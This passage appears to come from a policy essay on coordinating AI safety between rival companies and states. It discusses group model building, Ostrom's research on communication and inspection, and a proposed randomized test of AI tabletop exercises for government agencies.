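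Group model building relies on participants honestly sharing what they know. Officials from one government, or from close allies, have good reason to do so, but rival companies may hide how quickly they are advancing or exaggerate how much a safety rule would cost them. Rivals could still work together on a smaller question, such as how an accident at one company might spread to others, without revealing what their newest models can do.

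Ostrom's results on communication support regular talks between rivals, like the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. But the groups in her experiments could tell whether the resource was being overused, so talks about AI will probably need some form of inspection to work as well. It is also worth agreeing on penalties and emergency contacts in advance, because fast change may leave no time to negotiate them during a crisis.

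Researchers could test AI tabletop exercises without waiting for a disaster. They could choose 20 government agencies at random from those willing to take part, give ten of them an exercise and the other ten a briefing of the same length, and then run a surprise drill with a different scenario six months later. One measure could be whether an agency reaches the right foreign counterpart within an hour. If nine of the exercise group and three of the briefing group managed this, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance would be about 2 per cent. A result of eight against five would be inconclusive.
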